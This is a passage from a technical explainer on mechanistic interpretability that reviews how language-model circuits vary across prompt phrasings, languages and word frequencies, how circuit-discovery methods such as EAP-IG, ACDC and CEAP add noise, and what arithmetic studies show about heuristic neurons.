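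They compared circuits by listing the edges between heads and MLP blocks, together with the direction each signal uses. This gives 658,944 possible entries in GPT-2 Small. They chose this over listing only the heads and MLP blocks, or only the edges, because they found that the extra detail was crucial for good clusters. Then they repeatedly merged the most similar groups of circuits.

GPT-2 Small's circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference within either. Pythia-160M's circuits formed more clusters, each small, that followed the wording. Which prompt changes alter the circuit therefore depends on the model as well as the task. A researcher who varied only the wording would find a single cluster in GPT-2 Small and might conclude that its IOI circuit doesn't depend on phrasing.

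The two GPT-2 clusters still have a lot in common. Both use head 9.9, one of the name movers that copy the answer to the output, but the signals it receives in the two name orders point in partly opposite directions. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled as the second item in a parallel pair. The same signal is strong in code where, for example, "arr2" follows "arr1". When the answer comes first, that mark can't identify it, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

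These labels are only suggestive. In the researchers' automated test, 63% of GPT-2 Small's signals had a label that reliably distinguished strong examples of the signal from random text. But the signals differ regardless of their labels, and this difference affects how a union grows. When the name order changes, a union of signals gains a new set of inputs to head 9.9, while a union of heads gains nothing from 9.9 because it already includes that head.

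Franco and colleagues saw the same thing across languages. They translated IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. Prompts in the four languages shared many components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. The circuits clustered first by name order, then by language within each order, so swapping the two names changed the circuit more than translating the sentence did.

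Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed with each other more than those of the other languages did. Across the six possible pairs of languages, the average distance between circuits correlated with measures of how much the languages differ in syntax (0.83) and ancestry (0.88). In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. Six pairs is a very small sample, and the correlations may mostly reflect the gap between English and three closely related Romance languages.

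### Using one phrasing's circuit on another

Two phrasings can have different circuits even if either circuit would work for both. To check whether the difference matters, researchers can run the model on one phrasing with only the other phrasing's circuit intact. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* did this with 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each variant, it averaged EAP-IG scores across 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit, and tested that circuit on 200 prompts from another variant.

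A transfer counted as a failure if the borrowed circuit did worse than the variant's own by more than resampling noise could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. Transfer in only one direction suggests that one circuit contains most of what both variants need.

These are some of the faithfulness scores for IOI in GPT-2 Small:

| Circuit found on | Tested on: answer named first | Answer named second | Passive | Three people |
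|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer named first | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Answer named second | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Passive | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Three people | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The passive prompts end with a phrase such as "John was given drink by", and the three-person prompts have two people giving something to a third. The circuit traced from sentences that name the answer second has about 1,600 edges. It works better on the passive and three-person prompts than their own circuits do, and almost as well on sentences that name the answer first as the circuit traced from those sentences. Tracing all four phrasings would still enlarge the union, but many of the added edges would be unnecessary.

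The table also shows that the search is imperfect. On passive sentences, a borrowed circuit beat the one EAP-IG found by 0.33, which could not have happened if EAP-IG had found the best 5% of edges. Some of the other low scores may also come from failures of the search and not from differences between phrasings.

Adding people to the prompt does seem to require extra components in Llama. The circuit for two-person prompts scores only 0.57 on three-person prompts, while the three-person circuit scores 0.98 on both kinds of prompt. The comparison is less reliable for GPT-2 Small because it answers only 61% of the three-person prompts correctly.

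The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three come from replacing the names in IOI with labels such as "Person X", a change that failed in all three models. Another involves three-person sentences and sentences with an irrelevant clause inserted. The remaining three come from a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box, and all three involve the last box in the list.

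Even these pairs share many edges. Since all the circuits being compared have the same size, the Jaccard index J determines the share of one circuit's edges that the other lacks, which is (1 − J) / (1 + J):

| Circuits compared | Jaccard index | Edges missing from the other circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Same variant, separate halves of the prompts | 0.58 | 27% |
| Variants that transfer both ways (median) | 0.54 | 30% |
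| Variants that transfer one way (median) | 0.55 | 29% |
| Variants that transfer neither way (median) | 0.45 | 38% |
| Random sets of edges | 0.026 | 95% |

For most pairs, a new phrasing replaces only slightly more edges than a new set of prompts with the old phrasing. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of phrasing, because the same-phrasing circuits come from half as many prompts and are therefore noisier. Still, a researcher who found 30% new edges after rewording a task would greatly overestimate the effect of the wording by attributing them all to it.

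Low overlap doesn't imply poor transfer either. In Llama, the circuits for "10 + 50 =" and for "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:" have a Jaccard index of 0.35, so almost half of each circuit is missing from the other. Yet the symbolic circuit scores 1.00 on the worded questions, compared with 0.97 for their own circuit, and the worded circuit scores 0.90 on the symbolic prompts, compared with 0.93 for theirs. Circuits for three different wordings of the question scored 0.96 to 1.03 on one another's prompts. New wording brought in new edges here, but the model could perform the task without them.

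### Grouping prompts by their circuits

The same researchers tested whether averaging can hide two mechanisms in one circuit. They mixed IOI prompts with prompts in which a sequence of names repeats and the model must predict the next name. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for repeated sequences scores −0.47 on IOI, which is worse than ablating everything. But a circuit found on an even mixture of the two, with no more edges than before, scores 0.63 on both tasks. A circuit can therefore have high faithfulness even when it contains two mechanisms.

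To group the prompts before averaging, the method scores every edge on each prompt and keeps the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. It records which edges were kept as a list of ones and zeros, with about a million entries for Llama, and compresses that list to 20 numbers. A standard clustering algorithm groups prompts with similar numbers, and each group gets its own circuit.

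On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The clusters also separated the variants well in the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction. All the IOI prompts and 87 to 99% of the box prompts fell in a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for a random split. In four of the seven pairs, the cluster circuits worked clearly better on one variant than on the other. Random groups showed such a difference in two.

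For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than dividing the prompts at random. So the method can find large differences between phrasings, but a researcher couldn't rely on it to count the circuits in a dataset with subtler differences. The researchers also had to choose the number of clusters. They set it to the number of variants they had put in, because an automatic rule split the datasets of a single task too finely.

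### Models trained to have small circuits

Phrasings might share more of their circuits in a model that has too few connections for separate ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

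They then took 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The search learns which nodes to keep and sets all others to their average activation. A node is a single neuron or one channel of an attention head or the residual stream, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than equally accurate circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

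One circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 edges to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. In a post with the same title as the paper, Leo Gao (leogao, 2025) called such circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent". The search is designed to produce one circuit per task, but it is still informative that so few weights suffice for a whole set of prompts.

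The researchers who grouped the agreement templates used these published models to test whether sparsity merges the circuits of different templates. They wrote 16 templates for the quotation mark task and 16 for a task about the Python keywords "else" and "elif". *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports these average Jaccard indices for prompts from different templates:

| Model | Quotation marks | "else" and "elif" |
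|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |
| Dense, similar performance to the 3.7 million model | 0.369 | 0.393 |

Among the sparse models, those with fewer nonzero weights have more overlap between templates. But the dense model has more overlap than the comparable sparse one on quotation marks and the same amount on the other task. Overlap between the two tasks also rises with sparsity, until it is about as high as the overlap between quotation mark templates. The researchers suspect that the sparser models use the same components for several unrelated purposes and haven't merged the template circuits.

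The overlap between tasks could have more benign explanations. In a model with fewer working connections, circuits are drawn from a smaller set, which would make any two of them more alike. Some components may also do one general job that many tasks need. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which was much less true of a dense model. A weight could appear in the circuits of several tasks and still have a single clear function.

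The test also can't rule out a small core that all the templates share. The circuits being compared contain about 5.2% of the edges between whole heads and MLP blocks, and most reproduce the model's behaviour to within 2%, so they are probably larger than necessary. Every template could use the same few edges to match the quotation marks, and the average overlap could still be as low as 0.3 if the rest of each circuit were weak edges that vary from prompt to prompt.

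Smaller circuits have the opposite problem. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication, confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits but finds that the search can discard components the model relies on. One task used sentences that mention two people and end with "him" or "her", referring to the first. During the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Of 100 searches with different random starting points, 77 found a circuit that met the target, but many of these circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model chose the right pronoun in 81% of the same-gender sentences, so the search had removed components that could handle them.

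## How much of the union comes from the measuring method?

The union of per-prompt circuits can grow even if the model does exactly the same thing on every prompt. In the hypothetical example of a fixed procedure whose union reached thousands of components, selection errors caused the growth. Even without errors, the union can grow if the measuring method chooses arbitrarily among interchangeable components.

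Suppose a procedure has 50 steps, and the model has four interchangeable edges for each step. A search that keeps one of the four at random always returns 50 edges, and every circuit it returns works. After n circuits, the union has an average of

200 × (1 − 0.75^n)

edges, which is 50 after one circuit, 153 after five and 189 after ten. Each edge appears in only a quarter of the circuits, so reuse at the 50% threshold is zero. Low reuse is therefore no more reliable a sign of separate rules than a growing union is.

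### Copying rare and common words

Makou and colleagues looked for this effect in a task that requires the same procedure whatever words it contains. Each prompt has five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten more unrelated words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word. In the corrupted version, random words replace the repeated five, which leaves no pattern to copy.

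The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and matched the bands for word length. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each of these five conditions, they generated three separate sets of prompts and extracted a circuit from each set. They did this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits. Each circuit comes from 1,050 prompts, so it should be more stable than a circuit for a single prompt.

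The paper's search method, ACDC, starts with every edge between heads and MLP blocks and ablates them one at a time. If ablating an edge changes the output by less than a threshold, ACDC discards the edge. This makes the result sensitive to duplicates. Suppose edges X and Y can each carry the copied word. Ablating X has little effect because Y still works, so ACDC discards X. Y is then the only route left, so ACDC keeps it. In another run, a slightly larger measured effect for X could lead ACDC to keep X and discard Y.

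The circuits differed a lot, but mostly for reasons unrelated to frequency:

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Edges replaced, same band | Edges replaced, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 11% | 13% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 26% | 28% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 38% | 40% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 35% | 37% |
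| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 44% | 46% |

The last two columns are calculated with the earlier conversion, (1 − J) / (1 + J), and are approximate because the circuits vary somewhat in size. In the largest model, using prompts from another band replaces 46% of the edges, but even new prompts from the same band replace 44%.

The small remaining difference is statistically reliable in all five models, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words are also slightly bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, they contain 3.2% of all edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common words.

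### What the extra edges do

To see whether the differences matter, Makou and colleagues counted how many of the five conditions included each edge. The edges found in at least three conditions form a core that recovers at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models. The edges found in all five recover much less, 71% in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Interchangeable edges would produce this pattern, because a function that different circuits perform through different edges would be missing from the edges common to all five.

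Edges that appeared in only one band were also unstable. Between 87% and 93% of them appeared in only one of the three extractions, and about 1% in all three. Single-band edges alone gave an accuracy of zero.

If such edges did something specific to their band, adding them to the strict core should help mainly on that band. In Pythia-1.4B, adding them raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the gain carried over. Across the five models, 81% to 97% of the gain carried over. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one to three points. The gains from the band's edges are as large as the gap between the strict core and the full circuits, so the added edges may have included some that several bands share.

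That leaves an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on the edges' own band. The researchers attribute it to their choice of ablation, since it shrinks to at most 1.2 points when they ablate with zeros. For the three largest models, this evidence is weak because the added edges gained less than half a point on any band under zero ablation, which left almost no gain to compare between bands. With average activations, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant. There may therefore still be a modest real difference between bands.

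In a separate experiment that doesn't depend on ACDC, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last token with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band did no better. However, the swaps worked best in late layers, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. The swaps show that the bands represent the answer in the same way, but the model could still have computed it differently in each band.

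The main pattern also held for subject-verb agreement. Between 94% and 99% of the benefit carried over to other bands, and the edges shared by at least three conditions again recovered nearly all the performance. Only Pythia-410M had a significant advantage, of 1.9 points, on the band its circuit came from.

### Tests that let rejected edges back in

Many studies would have missed these differences because they use a source-level test, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one chosen edge. Information can then also flow along edges the search rejected, whereas an edge-level test keeps only the chosen edges.

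Makou and colleagues ran both tests on the edges shared by all five conditions. Accuracy was higher in the source-level test than in the edge-level test, by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B (about 97% versus about 12%). In Pythia-1.4B, a source-level test alone would make an inadequate set of edges look almost complete. Growth curves that count edges therefore need an edge-level test too, since otherwise edges outside the count produce much of the measured accuracy.

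### A task with two real mechanisms

Finding no separate mechanisms is informative only if the tests could have detected them. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. One rule requires the model to find an earlier occurrence of a query token and output the token that followed it, while the other requires it to ignore the rest of the context and look up the query in a table memorised during training.

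Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in three of the four layers impaired copying but not the memorised rule, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. So before tracing any circuits, the researchers could be confident that these six models used different components for the two rules.

The same search and tests then gave a very different result from the frequency experiment. Repeated circuits for one rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, and the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other.

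The tests can evidently detect a clean split between attention and MLP blocks, but mechanisms in a large pretrained model may share most of their components, which would make them harder to separate. The frequency experiment also had too little data to reliably detect an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. A component that matters on one prompt in a hundred can change average accuracy by at most one point, so these tests could easily miss the rare components that make a union grow.

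The experiment could not detect some other differences. ACDC keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and still have the same circuit. It also treats each MLP block as a single unit, although two bands could use different neurons or features inside it. The results are good evidence that much of the variation in edges between heads and blocks is spurious, but they can't be extended to the much lower reuse found among neurons. Changing word frequency is also a mild change compared with using a new template, which can alter the clues the model has to use.

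### Drawing the prompts again

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much circuits change when the prompts change but the task doesn't. The researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset, ran EAP-IG on each sample, and compared the resulting sets of edges in pairs. The average Jaccard index was 0.56 for the bootstrap samples, 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

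The averages combine very different cases, as the bootstrap results show:

| Task | Model | Jaccard index | Prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% |
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 11% |
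| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% |
| Agreement | GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 8% |

The circuit in the last row is perfectly stable, but it has only one edge. Without that row, the average falls to 0.50. The Llama circuits for IOI and agreement are also tiny, with 7 to 26 edges at the default settings. Their answers differ from the full model's on at least two-thirds of the prompts, so their instability is hard to interpret. The IOI result for GPT-2 Small is more informative because that circuit usually gives the model's answer, and a second sample replaces about a fifth of its edges.

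Bootstrapping probably exaggerates the instability, because each sample leaves out so many of the prompts. The overlap is lower under bootstrapping than under paraphrasing, but that isn't evidence that wording matters less than the random choice of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues also separated real variation between prompts from estimation error. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, they measured the exact effect of ablating each edge on every prompt. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with plain EAP, the one-gradient version of the method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

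The extra noise can make the union much larger. Suppose 10,000 weak edges each have an average effect of 0.02, and a circuit includes every edge that scores above 0.05. If the exact effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, and each circuit includes 13 or 14 of these edges. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.02, the threshold is only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and each circuit includes about 670. Different weak edges would pass the threshold on the next prompt, so the union would soon include most of the 10,000.

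Changing the method's settings can change nearly every edge in the circuit. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two variants of the method produced IOI circuits of six and nine edges that shared only one edge. Combining circuits made with different settings would therefore inflate the union even more than the disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP suggests.

### Conductance-based scoring

*Demystifying Variance* and its scoring method, CEAP, address one source of this noise. Both EAP-IG and CEAP move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps. At each step k, they record a component's activation a_k and the gradient g_k. They combine these numbers differently:

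EAP-IG score = (a_K − a_0) × average of the g_k

CEAP score = Σ g_k × (a_(k+1) − a_k)

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, even at steps where the activation hardly changes. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the activation's change in that step, which produces a quantity called conductance.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* gives an example of how weighting the gradients at every step equally can reverse a ranking. Over three steps, component A changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1, so its true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 2/3. Component B changes by 1 in every step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so its true effect is 1. CEAP gives both correct values. EAP-IG scores B correctly, but it multiplies A's total change of 5/3 by its average gradient of 2/3 to get about 1.11, and so ranks A above B.

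The paper proves that CEAP ranks components correctly when their effects are additive. In a real transformer, later layers combine those effects nonlinearly, so the proof doesn't guarantee that CEAP finds the right circuit.

CEAP often made circuits more repeatable. The researchers compared the two methods on separate samples of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. On the agreement, IOI and year-range tasks, the overlap between samples was higher with CEAP or about the same. They plot this overlap against circuit size for each template but give no overall figure for the reduction in variance. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful.

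Better overlap between averaged circuits also doesn't show how much more slowly a union of single-prompt circuits would grow. CEAP can remove some estimation error, but it can't remove real differences between prompts, and it doesn't determine which of several interchangeable edges the model needs.

### Ties and chance overlap

The method can also make circuits look too similar. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found an example in transformers trained to predict the next step of short logic proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Four tasks need a single proof rule and five combine several. The names and irrelevant premises vary at random, so the researchers know which rules each prompt requires.

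The researchers trained ordinary dense models and versions with 25% to 90% of the weights set to zero, then extracted three kinds of circuit from them. The smallest is a core of attention channels and neurons that preserves the prediction. The second is a wider graph that adds the components that read from and write to the residual stream. For the third, they ranked the components and kept as few as they could without exceeding a set limit on the model's error.

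The main comparison is between a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero. Choosing the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit gave an average Jaccard index of 0.67 between the models on prompts that both solved and 0.55 on near misses. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the program broke ties by taking whichever head came first in a list that has the same order for both models. Ties therefore tended to go to the same heads in both. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.03.

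Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave overlaps of 0.16 and 0.14. Selecting groups at random, weighted by their scores, gave 0.15 and 0.14, so the apparent agreement between the models came almost entirely from the order of a list.

The growth of a union could also reflect how the program breaks ties between heads, rather than anything about the model. Suppose each circuit includes ten heads from the same group of 100 with equal scores. If the program always takes the first ten in its list, the union of these heads stays at ten however many prompts are added. If it picks ten at random for each prompt, the union reaches about 65 after ten prompts and nearly 100 after 50.

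When Sheng and Fu extracted the core circuits twice, the share of components in them changed by one percentage point or less on average. This doesn't rule out an effect of the measuring method on the union, because two circuits of the same size can contain different components.

### Checks for spurious growth

Four checks can help to find out why a union is growing. These are the results to expect if only one cause is at work:

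| Check | Selection errors | Interchangeable components | Components that only some prompts need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract twice on the same prompts | Circuits differ | Circuits differ | Circuits match |
| Ablate a rare component where it appeared | No effect | Little effect | Large effect |
| Use one prompt's circuit on another | Works | Works | Often fails |
| Keep only the shared core | Works | May fail | Fails on those prompts |

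Extracting a circuit twice from the same prompts gives a baseline for how much the union grows for reasons other than differences between prompts. The repeat has to vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed or the order in which the search tries edges, because a method with no random element will otherwise return the same circuit, errors included. The check misses any bias that affects both runs, such as a fixed rule for breaking ties. High overlap can also be mostly chance if there are few candidates. In Sheng and Fu's sparse model, repeated extractions had a Jaccard index of about 0.80, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77.

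Ablating a rare component only on the prompts whose circuits include it keeps its effect from disappearing in an average over all prompts. That effect should be compared with the effect of ablating similar components outside those circuits. Sheng and Fu ran a related test on whole groups of components that were in the circuit for a combined task but not in the circuits for its separate rules. In the sparse model, ablating 20,509 of them lowered accuracy on one task from 97.5% to 29.5%. In the dense model, ablating 53,950, about two-thirds of all such components, left accuracy on another task unchanged at 53.5%, so being in a circuit doesn't guarantee that a component matters.

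If ablating a component has no effect, the model may still have been using it. Another component can take over, as the backup name movers do on IOI. Ablating the component together with its likely substitutes can reveal this, but the substitutes have to be identified first. Testing thousands of rare components also produces false positives. With 10,000 useless components and a 5% false-positive rate, about 500 would appear important.

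Swapping circuits between prompts tests whether the new components are necessary for the new prompt. It can find real differences. For example, the circuit for the sentence about senators pushed the model towards the wrong verb in the sentence about teachers. But a successful swap shows only that the borrowed circuit can produce the answer, and the model may normally use another route. Larger circuits also transfer better simply because they contain more components. Makou and colleagues report that in Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common ones, while the reverse swap reached 72%. A swap can also fail because the search missed something both prompts need.

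Keeping only the shared core is the most direct test of whether the rest of the union is dispensable, if it is done at the edge level and on new prompts. The result depends on what counts as shared. In the invented procedure with four interchangeable edges per step, a core of edges found in at least three of five circuits would cover only about 41% of the steps, so it would fail even though the procedure never changed. The same rule recovered 99% of performance in the copying task, which suggests that ACDC's choices there were far less arbitrary.

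A core can also pass on average while failing on the few prompts that need rare components outside it. The researcher would have to examine each failure, and ablate the rare components on those prompts, to find out whether the failures are noise or come from a part of the task that the core can't do.

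## What does arithmetic show about algorithms and heuristics?

Arithmetic is good for testing why some components appear on only some prompts, because researchers can list every prompt in a task, such as all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, and already know several procedures that would solve it. In the best-known study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models calculate with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each apply to some prompts and raise the scores of plausible answers. Later studies, some on closely related models, found more structure than that phrase suggests.

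### Finding the heuristics

The study's main model, Meta's Llama3-8B, has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so it has to produce the whole answer in one step. For each of the four basic operators, the researchers took 100 prompts that the model answers correctly and patched in activations from other calculations. Only six attention heads mattered for addition, subtraction and division, and only 20 for multiplication. Circuits made of those heads and all the MLP blocks had an average faithfulness of 0.96.

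The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the residual stream. These worked well only at the final token and only from layer 16 onwards, so the MLP blocks in the last 16 layers probably write the answer. Keeping the 200 neurons with the largest average effect in each of those layers, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. That makes 3,200 neurons per operator, not counting those in the earlier MLP blocks, which kept running normally.

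To see what the neurons do, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each one's activation for pairs of numbers from 0 to 300. They recognised several kinds of rule:

- A number or the answer lies in some range.
- It leaves a particular remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
- It has particular digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
- The two numbers are equal.
- In division, the answer is one of a few unrelated values.

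A program then matched neurons to rules. If 1,000 prompts fit a rule, for example, the program took the 1,000 prompts on which a neuron was most active and matched the neuron to the rule if at least 600 of them fit. For rules about the answer, it also factored in how much the neuron raised the correct answer's logit.

By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons follow at least one rule. The test is lenient, though, because a neuron has to match only one rule from a long list, and a match counts even if the rule fails on up to 40% of the prompts that activate the neuron most.

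### Following 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues use "226 − 68 =" as their running example. In the first layer, some neurons respond to properties of each number at that number's token. One responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy information about the two numbers and the minus sign to the final token.

From layer 16 onwards, neurons at the final token respond to this information. Some fire because the first number is even, and one in layer 16 appears to respond when the second number ends in 8. The researchers call these neurons indirect heuristics. Each depends on only one of the two numbers, so it can't favour the right answer by itself, but later layers can use its output. A neuron in layer 24 is a direct heuristic. It fires when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits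 of numbers in that range.

Several rules can together identify 158 even if none does so alone. Of the 31 numbers from 150 to 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and a further rule for numbers with a 5 in the tens place would single out 158. Each neuron adds a little to the logits of the numbers that fit its rule, and the model outputs the number with the highest total, rather than eliminating candidates one by one.

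### Removing the heuristics

If these heuristics produce the answers, removing one should mainly lower accuracy on the prompts it covers. Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one heuristic to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that the heuristic covers and 100 that it doesn't. Accuracy on the covered prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and by less on the others. The model still answered most of the covered prompts correctly. The researchers attribute this partly to heuristics not always firing when they should, and partly to other heuristics that support the same answer.

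In a second experiment, they chose which neurons to remove for each prompt. They listed the rules that the prompt's numbers and answer satisfy, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 well-matched neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training checkpoint they tested.

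The researchers chose those neurons from the arithmetic alone, without measuring any effects on the prompt, so the rules must capture something real. But the result doesn't rule out a more systematic procedure. Some of the neurons directly promote the correct answer, so removing them would also break a model that had worked out the answer by a strict algorithm and used these neurons only to output it. The experiment also used only prompts that Pythia-6.9B answered correctly, and the model answers just 43% of the prompts correctly overall and 4% of the subtractions.

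Llama3-8B does much better, with 97% accuracy on addition and 84% on multiplication. To find out why it sometimes fails, the researchers compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. The failed prompts matched more heuristic neurons on average, not fewer as the researchers had suspected, but the neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower. The difference is small, but it suggests the errors come from rules that fire too weakly or promote the right number too little, rather than from missing rules.

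### Neurons for one sum and for a whole operator

Pythia-6.9B has 18 layers in the range that the experiment covered, so 25 neurons per layer makes about 450 for one prompt. It would be a mistake to divide Llama's 3,200 by 450 and conclude that a whole operator needs seven times as many neurons as one calculation:

| Count | Model | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 450 neurons | Pythia-6.9B | Removing them breaks the answer to one prompt |
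| 3,200 neurons | Llama3-8B | Keeping them preserves most answers for one operator |
| 88 features | Anthropic's 18-layer model | Average number active at one token of general text |
| 2,931 features | Anthropic's 18-layer model | Number active on at least 10 of 10,000 sums |

The first two rows come from different models and measure different things. Removing 450 neurons may break an answer that needs 2,000 neurons, or one that needs only 50 of the 450.

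Redundancy can make the gap between the two kinds of count very large. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". They removed almost all the other neurons in the same six layers and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place and 4.56 with all six removed. Removing only one of the six gave 0.07 at most, so someone testing them one at a time would conclude that none was necessary.

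The 3,200 neurons aren't a union of per-prompt circuits either. The researchers ranked neurons by their average effect over 100 prompts, which can miss neurons for rules that seldom apply. With numbers up to 300 and no negative answers, there are 45,451 possible subtractions, and the two numbers are equal in 301 of them. A random sample of 100 has about an even chance of containing none of these. One neuron for equal numbers was included, but it also promotes other single-digit answers.

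The two feature counts at least come from the same model. If a sum activates about as many features at its final token as ordinary text does, the whole task involves more than 30 times as many features as one prompt. But many active features may have no effect on the answer.

The union over several operators is easier to estimate. Nikankin and colleagues write that about 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique. This probably means that about 45% of the neurons in two operators' combined lists appear in only one of them, because the paper's appendix gives an average Jaccard index of 54% between two lists. By the earlier conversion, two such lists share about 70% of their neurons, or 2,240. The four lists then contain at least about 4,200 different neurons, if nearly every neuron serves three operators, and at most about 6,100, if the same 2,240 serve all four. Covering four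 operators instead of one therefore makes the list between 30% and 90% longer. If 45% of each list instead served no other operator, the four lists would contain 7,500 to 9,300 different neurons.

### Digit by digit

Many of the heuristics may be parts of a more orderly procedure. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that models work out the hundreds, tens and units of an answer in separate groups of neurons. To find the groups, they gave each neuron a Fisher score for each digit position:

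Fisher score = variation in average activation between digit pairs / variation within each pair

For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all require 7 + 1 in the units place. A neuron scores highly for units if its activation is nearly the same on all three but changes when the last digits do.

The researchers then swapped one group's activations between two sums. The model normally answers 578 to 347 + 231 and 773 to 261 + 512. If the units group controls only the last digit, moving its activations from the second sum to the first should give 573. These are the shares of prompts on which the model's answer changed in exactly the intended way:

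| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
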